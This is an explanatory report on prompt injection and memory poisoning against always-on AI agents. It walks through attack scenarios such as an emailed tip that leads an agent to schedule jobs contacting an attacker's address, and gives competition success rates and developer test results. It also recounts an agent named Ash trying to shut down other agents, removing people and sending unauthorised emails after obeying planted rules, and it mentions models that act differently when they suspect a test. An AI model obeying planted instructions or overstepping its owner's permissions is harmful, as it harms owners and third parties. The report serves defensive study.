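In the main scenario, an attacker emails a harmless-looking tip about a daily "health check" that includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds its note and schedules a daily job that contacts the attacker's web address.

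OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, but that rule doesn't help here because the owner asked for one. The owner can see that the agent used the scheduler, but not that a stranger supplied the address. The agent is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Maloyan and Namiot traced this scenario through OpenClaw's source code as it stood on 27 April 2026. They confirmed, for example, that the scheduler would accept any web address. The attack works only if the owner has switched on scheduling and outgoing network access. The other three scenarios are sketches, and some of their steps still needed checking. OpenClaw puts markers and a warning around untrusted text, but no software later checks where the details of an action came from. The paper proposes a "provenance gate" to make that check.

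The paper sets out a plan for measuring how often such attacks succeed, but reports only two small trials so far. In one, a model received the saved note, OpenClaw's warning and the owner's request, and it scheduled a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts. A two-stage version gave the same result in 7 of 10. Both trials used a single unnamed model rather than a running agent, so they show that the warning is weak but not that the whole attack chain would work.

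A related attack did work on a live agent in *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. Someone inspecting Ash's memory would have found only the link, not the new rules. Ash followed them, trying to shut down other agents, removing people from the server and sending unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents.

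### How often saved content changes later behaviour

SafeBreach had already shown that a notification could plant a false name in Gemini's memory. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) then showed that a made-up rule in OpenClaw's memory kept affecting its replies after the attacker had gone. Three other studies have measured rates.

The test in *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of an ambient agent. The researchers placed misleading but ordinary-looking content in an email, a chat, a forum or a marketplace listing. OpenClaw read it during a legitimate task and could update its memory. It then received a harmless task in a new session, with that memory but without the earlier conversation. The attacker got the intended result in 372 of 480 trials (78%) across four models.

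In half of the trials, the agent came across the content during a scheduled task instead of one a user had just requested. This made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the attack succeeded in 47 of 60 scheduled trials and 50 of 60 requested ones. In the email and chat scenarios, the agent completed the later task correctly but also sent a copy to a destination the attacker had chosen, so the owner might not notice anything.

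Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found much lower rates for OpenClaw. They ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the attacker's content got into memory and, if it did, whether it influenced a later session.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content entered memory | 34% | 67% |
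| Saved content influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The gap in what was saved was widest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction, of which 8% entered OpenClaw's memory and 65% entered Hermes's.

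The 5% and 78% figures for the same program are hard to reconcile. The models differed, and Ma and colleagues used four carefully built scenarios in which the later task depended on the kind of detail the attacker had planted. The two papers also describe OpenClaw's memory differently. Ma and colleagues say it reloads its memory files at the start of every session. If both descriptions are right for the versions and settings tested, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. Dash and colleagues also simplified how emails and chat messages reached the agent. They pasted the content into the prompt with a label marking it as external, whereas a working agent would have fetched it with a tool.

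The third study, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), examined what can happen once an attacker has altered an agent's files. The researchers connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe (payment processing) accounts and tested 12 kinds of harm, such as leaking private data or issuing an unwanted refund. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives the success rates, to the nearest percent, before and after they altered one part of the agent's saved state.

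| Model | Nothing altered | False memories | Altered identity and rules | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 81% | 63% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 44% | 33% | 55% |

The choice of model matters, but even the most resistant model became at least three times as likely to do harm. These figures don't measure how easily a stranger could cause this by email, because the researchers sent their prompts to the agent through Telegram, the kind of channel an owner would use, and installed the malicious skills themselves.

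Wang, Tu and colleagues also tried telling the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of hostile changes that went through fell from 87% to 5% on average. The share of legitimate updates that went through, such as noting a contact's details, fell from 100% to about 6%, so the models hardly distinguished between the two. An owner could still approve the legitimate updates by hand, but would have to review nearly everything the agent tried to save.

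## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

In a public competition with about 272,000 attempts, between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. Developers report lower rates for some newer models. Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem for an agent that strangers can email as often as they like.

### From an email contest to a wider competition

Microsoft ran an early contest of this kind, LLMail-Inject, in the winter of 2024–25. Participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user had not requested. The settings combined different models and defences, and in some of them the assistant first had to pick the hostile email out of a mailbox. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attacks, and the winning teams got past several of the defences. The task closely resembles an ambient agent's daily work, but the models were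 small and are now long out of date.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers supported the competition. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, most of them from 2025. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of about 3.2%.

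Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and home automation, 15 involved programming agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. In each, a user had given the agent a harmless task, and the attacker controlled one piece of the content the agent would read. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains text meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

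In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid this in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the criteria for success in only about half of those. The 16% may be the more relevant figure for someone whose agent works overnight, because an honest report in the morning doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

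Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for programming agents. This is bad news for ambient agents, which mostly work through tools. However, the programming scenarios drew on transcripts of real work, and the organisers suspect that this realism helped the models behave as they had in training.

### Impersonation and requests hidden in ordinary content

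Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts by strategy. Attempts that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%. Impersonating an authority or the user succeeded 3.4% of the time, as did hiding a request in legitimate-looking content, and each of these two strategies appeared in roughly four in ten attempts. Claims of urgency succeeded 3.3% of the time, and emotional manipulation succeeded least often, at 1.6%.

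These differences are small, and an average attempt combined four strategies, so the figures don't isolate any one strategy's effect. But they suggest that a defence against one style of attack would leave many others that work about as well. Some attacks also needed little tailoring. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks that beat a strong model often also worked on weaker ones. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A product that sends some tasks to a cheaper model may therefore be exposed to attacks that its best model would usually resist.

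General ability did not reliably predict resistance to the attacks. Across the models, scores on a test of difficult science questions correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for the rerun, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

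The competition gave attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email would rarely have. They could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and got immediate feedback. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That seems right for a typical stranger but is less certain for a skilled attacker, because the rates also include hundreds of thousands of failed attempts, many of them presumably early drafts.

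### What 200 attempts would achieve

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The attack success rate per attempt, p, is 0.005 for Opus 4.5. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other models in the competition.

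| Model | Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 7% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 14% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 18% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

Only the first column holds measurements. The other two assume independent attempts, and real attempts can depart from that assumption in either direction.

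If attempts tend to fail together, the chance of at least one success is lower than if they were independent. For example, if an agent has no access to the tool an attack needs, the 200th copy of the email will fail just like the first. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. VentureBeat reported the figure from Anthropic's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success, and 200 would be practically certain to produce one. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The average single-attempt rate probably combines test cases where attacks succeeded quickly with others where they hardly ever succeeded.

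An attacker who learns from failed attempts has a higher chance of success than the formula gives. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But for several models they rose faster for a while, somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. An attacker who emails an ambient agent usually gets less feedback than the participants did, though an agent that replies to strangers provides some.

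Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds. Many attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model. The reverse presumably happens too, so an email that an agent ignored the first time could work if sent again unchanged.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many people. At a success rate of 0.5%, one email to each of 200 similar agents would produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the agents run the same model with similar settings, the same email may fail on all of them or succeed on several. Repeated attempts on one owner give a mail filter more chances to notice a pattern. Ordinary correspondence doesn't count as an attempt, however many emails an agent reads.

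### What developers report for newer models

The results in the table come from developers' system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Cross gives the share of attacks that GPT-6 Sol resisted, which is converted in the table to the share that succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
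| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
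| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

In the two rows for Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in a restricted programming environment, but a majority did when the model worked through a computer screen, even with safeguards. A single figure for a model's resistance therefore means little without a description of the model's task.

The results from Gray Swan's test are easier to compare because all four models faced up to 15 attempts. The success rate for Opus 5 was less than half that for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, 2.0% after 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt and about 24% after 200. That would be a clear improvement on the 63% for Opus 4.5, but the two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic has since released newer models and called one of them, Mythos 5.1, "our most robust model to date" on an external test of indirect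 prompt injection.

The browser result for Opus 5 is impressive, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They weren't a random sample, and real attackers will look for attacks the testers left out.

The two rows for GPT-6 Sol, covered in OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), are the most relevant to an ambient agent. Indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but an attack sent by email is indirect, so the headline figure of 99.99% is a poor measure of how safe an inbox is. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weakness. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against it, and it did worse when attacks arrived through tools and external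 content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra, the model on which dots launched, significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the improvement comes from training against attacks that other models generate. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its GPT models, observe how they respond and try again. It then used GPT-Red when training the models in its products, and reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct injection. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to find weaknesses, but a model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker's methods better than those of a person who thinks differently, so tests by outsiders remain important.

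Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, have also objected to how Anthropic presented its results in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card reported this under a reassuring headline without drawing attention to it. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test. Both findings can be right if they use different tests or compare Mythos 5 with different earlier models, so a buyer who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

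Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its alignment tests, which look for undesirable behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these results and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. These were not injection tests, but if a model is more suspicious of an email because it looks like part of a test, attacks will succeed more often in real use than in testing.

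### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence about how often criminals attempt these attacks on working agents. Google considered such attacks very rare in 2025, and Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak. Both companies can see far more of their own systems than outsiders can, but they have an interest in the answer and can count only the attacks they recognise. They are most likely to miss successful attacks that hide themselves, as the competition required attacks to do.

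Cross cites an IBM estimate that a data breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate is based on actual incidents, some organisations have suffered such breaches, but an average cost doesn't show how many. Expensive breaches are also more likely than cheap ones to be noticed.

Researchers can look for attacks in progress by using software to collect public web pages and search them for planted instructions. Repeating the search every few months would show whether such pages are becoming more common, but not whether any agent read the pages or obeyed the instructions. Some of the instructions will be jokes, tests, or attempts to improve a page's standing with AI search tools, and researchers have to count these separately from attempts to steal or destroy something.

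A crawl reveals even less about attacks on ambient agents, because their inboxes, calendars and notifications are private. Any researcher may find an instruction planted on a web page, but only the mail service, the recipient and the recipient's agent handle an email. Email also lets an attacker choose the recipient and the moment, whereas an attacker who uses a web page has to hope that a suitable agent visits. Finding few hostile pages on the public web would therefore be weak evidence that hostile emails are rare, and an increase in hostile pages need not mean an increase in hostile emails.

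Mail services are in the best position to measure this because they already scan messages for spam and fraud. They could publish how many messages contain instructions aimed at AI agents, although the count would again leave out any that their filters missed. Security companies used a similar method to count this autumn's surge in malicious calendar invitations.

### What the benchmarks leave out

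A model with a low score rarely obeys hostile text in the settings tested, but those settings largely leave out several of the dangers an ambient agent faces.

The first gap is that Gray Swan's competition did not vary whether a message came from a genuine address, a lookalike domain or a stolen account. Participants could write that they were an administrator or the account's owner, but they controlled only the text in one part of the content. The 3.4% success rate for impersonation therefore measures how models respond to a written claim of identity. *SudoBench*, the test of paired office tasks, comes closer to measuring how models use evidence about a sender, because it compared models with and without verified information about a document's author. An equivalent test for email could give a model the same message with a DMARC pass, with a DMARC failure and with no DMARC result.

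These tests also cover false facts poorly. The competition gave attackers a specific harmful action to cause, and most of the strategies found in it tell the agent what to do or give it a reason to obey. A false report of a price increase does neither, and the harm may come from an action that looks reasonable, such as cancelling a contract. A tester has to decide what the agent should have checked before acting, which is harder than comparing its actions with a list of forbidden ones. Dash and colleagues tested part of this problem by measuring how often plausible false facts entered an agent's memory.

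Attackers in the competition tried to trigger home-automation actions, such as opening a garage door, but they used text rather than false sensor readings. The studies of smart-home data described earlier cover faults, staged scenes and conflicts between users and sensors. A benchmark for forged readings would need attackers who choose plausible values at plausible times, and a record of what really happened in the house.

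Finally, every scenario in the competition began with a user's request. An ambient agent often has only a standing instruction, such as "deal with my invoices", and the incoming message determines what it does next. That may make it harder for the model to tell that a request doesn't belong to its task. In the *ZoneClaw* trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded about as often during scheduled work as during tasks a user had just requested, but a schedule set by the owner differs from an event sent by a stranger. The competition's participants also had to succeed with a single message, whereas a stranger can write to an ambient agent for weeks, and the agent may remember the earlier messages.

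Most of these tests leave out the approvals or other safeguards that products like Dots, Muse and Gemini Spark add to their models. In the screen test of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a modest improvement. Other safeguards may do much better, especially those that limit what an agent can do after a hostile message has deceived it. However, a product may connect a model to more accounts than any test did. A useful test would run the whole product with realistic accounts for several weeks and count both successful attacks and legitimate requests the agent wrongly ignored.

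## How should an agent weigh authenticity before it acts?

An ambient agent can seldom be certain that an event is genuine, and it would do very little if it waited for certainty. It needs a way to decide how much confidence is enough, which depends on the action as well as the evidence, because ordering coffee by mistake harms the owner far less than unlocking the door for a burglar.

### A threshold that depends on the action

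Suppose acting on a genuine event gains the owner B and acting on a false one loses L, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the event is genuine, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if:

p > L / (B + L)

The agent should act only above this threshold. B and L can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. If ignoring a genuine event would do harm, B includes the value of avoiding that harm. "Genuine" here has to cover authority and truth as well as authenticity.

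Doctors reason in the same way when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer that finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derive a similar ratio for an AI system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage of text. They point out that even a more capable model can't determine how harmful each mistake would be, because that depends on where people use it. A better model may estimate p more accurately, but the harm from an unlocked door varies from home to home.

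### Reordering coffee and unlocking a door

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A message arrives in a housemate's name. Nine in ten such messages are genuine, so before any check the odds are 9 to 1. The agent then applies a check that 98% of genuine messages and 20% of forged ones pass. A genuine message is therefore 0.98/0.20 = 4.9 times as likely to pass as a forged one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by it:

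9 × 4.9 = 44.1, so the odds are 44.1 to 1 and p = 44.1/45.1 ≈ 97.8%

If the housemate wants more coffee, B is 5 and L is 10 for the nuisance of an unwanted delivery, so the threshold is 10/15, or 66.7%. If the housemate wants the front door unlocked, B is still 5, but L is 500 because a stranger might walk in, so the threshold rises to 500/505, or 99.0%. The same message with the same check is enough to order the coffee but not to unlock the door. A second, independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 441 to 1, which is enough for both actions.

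| Evidence | Probability that the message is genuine | Reorder coffee (66.7%) | Unlock the door (99.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90.0% | Yes | No |
| Check failed | 18.4% | No | No |
| Check passed | 97.8% | Yes | No |
| Check passed, plus an independent signal | 99.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Check passed, plus a signal from the same compromised source | 97.8% | Yes | No |

The agent is confident enough that the message is authentic to order the coffee before it checks anything. Checking is still useful, because the agent would not place the order if the message failed. For the door, this check alone is useless, because the agent should leave the door locked whether the message passes or fails.

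Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, build a method on the principle that a check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. In their example, an agent has a delivery address it saved sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and it shouldn't send if it can't confirm. They prove that when a check is imperfect, the right decision can change as the stakes rise, from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check.

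In the housemate example, if the check takes no time or effort, these boundaries fall where L is about 1.1 and about 220. Below 1.1, even a failed check wouldn't justify ignoring the message, and above 220, even a passed check wouldn't justify acting on it. Checks that are useless alone can also be useful together. For example, the second signal alone would give 98.9%, just below the threshold for the door.

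In a simulated test, a system by Wang, Wang and colleagues spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. But the system had the true reliability of each check, which an agent reading mail from strangers usually has to estimate.

### Two signals from one source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two checks is valid only if the checks are independent among forged messages and also among genuine ones. Within each group, passing one check must not change the probability of passing the other.

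Suppose a thief controls the housemate's email account. If the agent replies to ask whether the housemate really wants the door open, the thief is as likely to say yes as the housemate would be, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 97.8%. Two sensors connected to one compromised hub have the same problem, because whoever controls the hub can make them agree.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose the second signal appears with 90% of genuine messages and normally with 9% of forged ones, a ratio of 10. If the attacker also controls the source of that signal in half of the forgeries that pass the first check, the ratio falls to about 1.8 and the combined probability to 98.8%, so the door should stay locked. A developer who adds up reassuring signs without asking how many accounts or devices an attacker would need to control will overestimate how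 confident the agent should be.

### Senders who pass the check

The example assumes that the check stops 80% of forgeries, but a message from a lookalike domain can pass email checks as easily as a genuine one. According to *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a phishing detector, about 90% of emails in one open phishing collection impersonated someone from accounts or domains that the attackers controlled, and only 10% forged the sender's address.

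If forged messages to the agent followed that pattern, and the 90% passed as often as genuine ones, a pass would raise the probability that a message is genuine from 90% to just 90.7%. The collection may not resemble any particular owner's inbox, but the calculation shows how a check can work well against one kind of forgery and lose nearly all its value when attackers switch to another. The agent then needs evidence that the attacker can't create alone, such as a sender's domain that matches the owner's past correspondence.

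An agent can't detect a hacked account by checking the domain, the address or the years of earlier messages, because all of them are real. In 2025, attackers used compromised accounts to send phishing to the victims' colleagues and business partners, according to Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom*. The agent can still check whether the request is unusual for that sender, and it can contact the sender through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

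A sender can also be who they appear to be but have no right to what they ask. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in voice agents that listen continuously. Such an agent is right to act only if the speech was addressed to it, the speaker was entitled to make the request, and the agent heard the words correctly. The probability that all three conditions hold can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the joint probability is about 86%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

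For an agent that reads messages, the corresponding conditions are authenticity, authority and truth. Suppose the check gives a 97.8% probability of authenticity, and the agent estimates authority and truth at 95% each. If these are independent, p is about 88%, which is enough for coffee but far too low for the door. An agent that compared only the 97.8% with its threshold would be overconfident even if that number were exactly right.

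Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision step that weighs several kinds of evidence. On recorded audio, it reduced the share of side talk that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The agent still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming its clarifying questions succeeded. The researchers measured authority by whether the voice matched an enrolled user, and assumed that enrolled users may request anything the agent can do. The assumption about enrolled users would fail for a plumber who may move an appointment but not open the back door.

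### Odds that attackers can change

The starting odds of 9 to 1 also change as attack rates rise and fall. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry group that tracks phishing, records a 40% rise in phishing by text message in a single quarter and an 88% rise in email fraud aimed at wire transfers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the criminal service Tycoon2FA fell 92% in volume after an operation to disrupt the service.

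If forged messages rose by 88% and genuine ones stayed level, the odds that a message is genuine would fall from 9:1 to 4.8:1. For a message that passed the check, the probability of being genuine would fall from 97.8% to 95.9%, which would hardly matter for most tasks.

A bigger difficulty is that attackers choose what to forge. They gain more from unlocking a door than from ordering coffee, so a request to unlock a door is more likely to be forged than an average message from the same apparent sender. If half of such requests were forged, a request that passed the check would have an 83.1% chance of being genuine. The second signal would raise this to only 98.0%, which would no longer be enough for the agent to open the door. An agent that learned its odds from everyday messages would underestimate this risk.

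Research on industrial control systems addressed this problem before ambient agents existed. In *iSTRICT* (2018) and *Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023), a device must decide whether to trust commands or data from a cloud service that an attacker may have taken over. The device's starting estimate of the probability that the service is compromised comes from a model of how attacker and defender compete for control of it, rather than from a past average. An agent's developer is unlikely to work out such a model for every kind of message. A cruder approach is to assume that a request is more likely to be fake if it would be valuable to a thief.

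### The case for the model's judgement

Nobody can supply exact odds and likelihood ratios for every message in an inbox, but a language model can process the wording, the earlier correspondence and the owner's plans together, much as a human assistant would. The strongest argument for relying on this ability is how attacks have changed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, 11 March 2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into doing what an attacker wants. Early injections often just told the model what to do, but newer ones look like office correspondence and give a plausible reason for the request. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025, and in testing it worked on ChatGPT half the time. A filter that classifies these messages as hostile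 or harmless has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

The model choosing the action has more of that context, which may show that the owner asked only for a summary, or that the supposed colleague left the company in May. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. It also expects that a "maximally intelligent AI model" would resist social engineering better than a human worker.

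But OpenAI doesn't recommend relying on judgement alone. Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer provides training in recognising dishonest claims, expects some to succeed anyway, and uses software to cap refunds. Shadwell and Spânu also concede that building a model with the best possible resistance isn't always feasible or worth the cost.

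The owner's instructions affect how well an agent can judge whether a message is authentic. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns that a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hostile content to mislead the model. A narrow request gives the model something to compare an incoming message with, but an always-on agent's standing instructions are often too broad for that.

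Good judgement also means giving more weight to worse mistakes, and models have done this badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip difficult questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models almost never skipped, even when the penalty made answering a poor bet. Their stated confidence was still useful. On the hardest set of questions, all ten models in the main comparison scored better at high penalties when the researchers decided for them whether to answer, by comparing that confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty.

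*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found large differences between models in when they acted on a prediction and when they passed it to a person. Some tended to act even when they were right little more than half the time, while others tended to pass the decision on even when they were right 90% of the time. Neither size nor model family predicted which a model would do. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%.

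These models are smaller or older than those in today's leading agents, and the tests used no deceptive messages. The results still support having the model estimate p and ordinary software compare it with the threshold. This prevents the model from applying the same threshold to a door as to a coffee order. But if a convincing fake email leads the model to estimate p at 99.9%, the software will still approve the action.

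### Does the request fit its setting?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026) that much of the research on defences addresses the wrong problem. Most defences try to separate instructions from data. In the paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can tell that the request is inside an email, but it needs to know whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignored all such statements would be safe from false approvals, but it would also ignore every real one.

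Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose contextual integrity as a better framework. Helen Nissenbaum developed this theory to explain privacy. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Whether a flow fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions, and the terms become the permission the owner has given.

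The first experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely stated or implied that the assistant already had permission to reply. In the other, it merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a filter for injections, were tested on telling the emails apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was slightly unfair because the filters were given only the email and not what the owner had allowed, but filters in real products often work under the same restriction.

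Training against injections didn't help either. When the owner had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim. SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injections, replied to 88%. Both also replied to many of the neutral emails, so the false claim explains only a small part of the failure, which was mostly that the models ignored the limits of the owner's request.

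In the best-known result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attack emails to an assistant running on the same model and revised them after feedback on each attempt. Across 150 scenarios, 96.7% of the attacks eventually produced an email that the owner hadn't authorised, compared with 0.67% for the original messages. Most of the successful attack emails made a false permission look as if it came from the owner. Without further changes, the best of them also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

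The attacker had considerable advantages. It had access to the assistant's standing instructions and could make up to 45 attempts per scenario. Those instructions told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, so the 96.7% success rate doesn't show that the assistant would have disclosed a bank statement. The hardest finding to dismiss is that the attacker's first email, sent before it had any feedback, worked 61.4% of the time.

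Two further experiments had no attacker. In one, the owner let the agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. Without earlier examples, three models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After a history of ordinary requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7% of cases and the other two in about 24%. In the other experiment, an email thread contained one request that the owner had authorised and one that would send information outside the organisation. Across 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the information 6 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and GPT-5.2 65 times. Stating plainly that outside messages needed the owner's approval reduced this to 12 times for GPT-5.2 and zero for the others.

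These last results are encouraging because much of the failure came from the agent not knowing what the owner allowed, and a sentence from the owner supplied that information. But such a sentence doesn't establish whether a claim in an email is true, and the paper's theoretical argument is about claims the agent can't check.

### How far "always" is justified

The argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made the approval up. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, q, in both:

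chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the genuine request = q + (1 − q) = 1

When an agent has no information that distinguishes a spoofed input from a genuine one, it can reduce its chance of acting on the spoofed input only by increasing its chance of ignoring the genuine one. At least one of those chances must be 50% or more. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because it can't supply the missing information.

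Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that this result is conditional, so it doesn't prove that every agent will face such a pair of situations. If the agent can look up the approval in a system the attacker can't alter, the two situations no longer look identical and the theorem doesn't apply. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents act more independently, which is reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish it.

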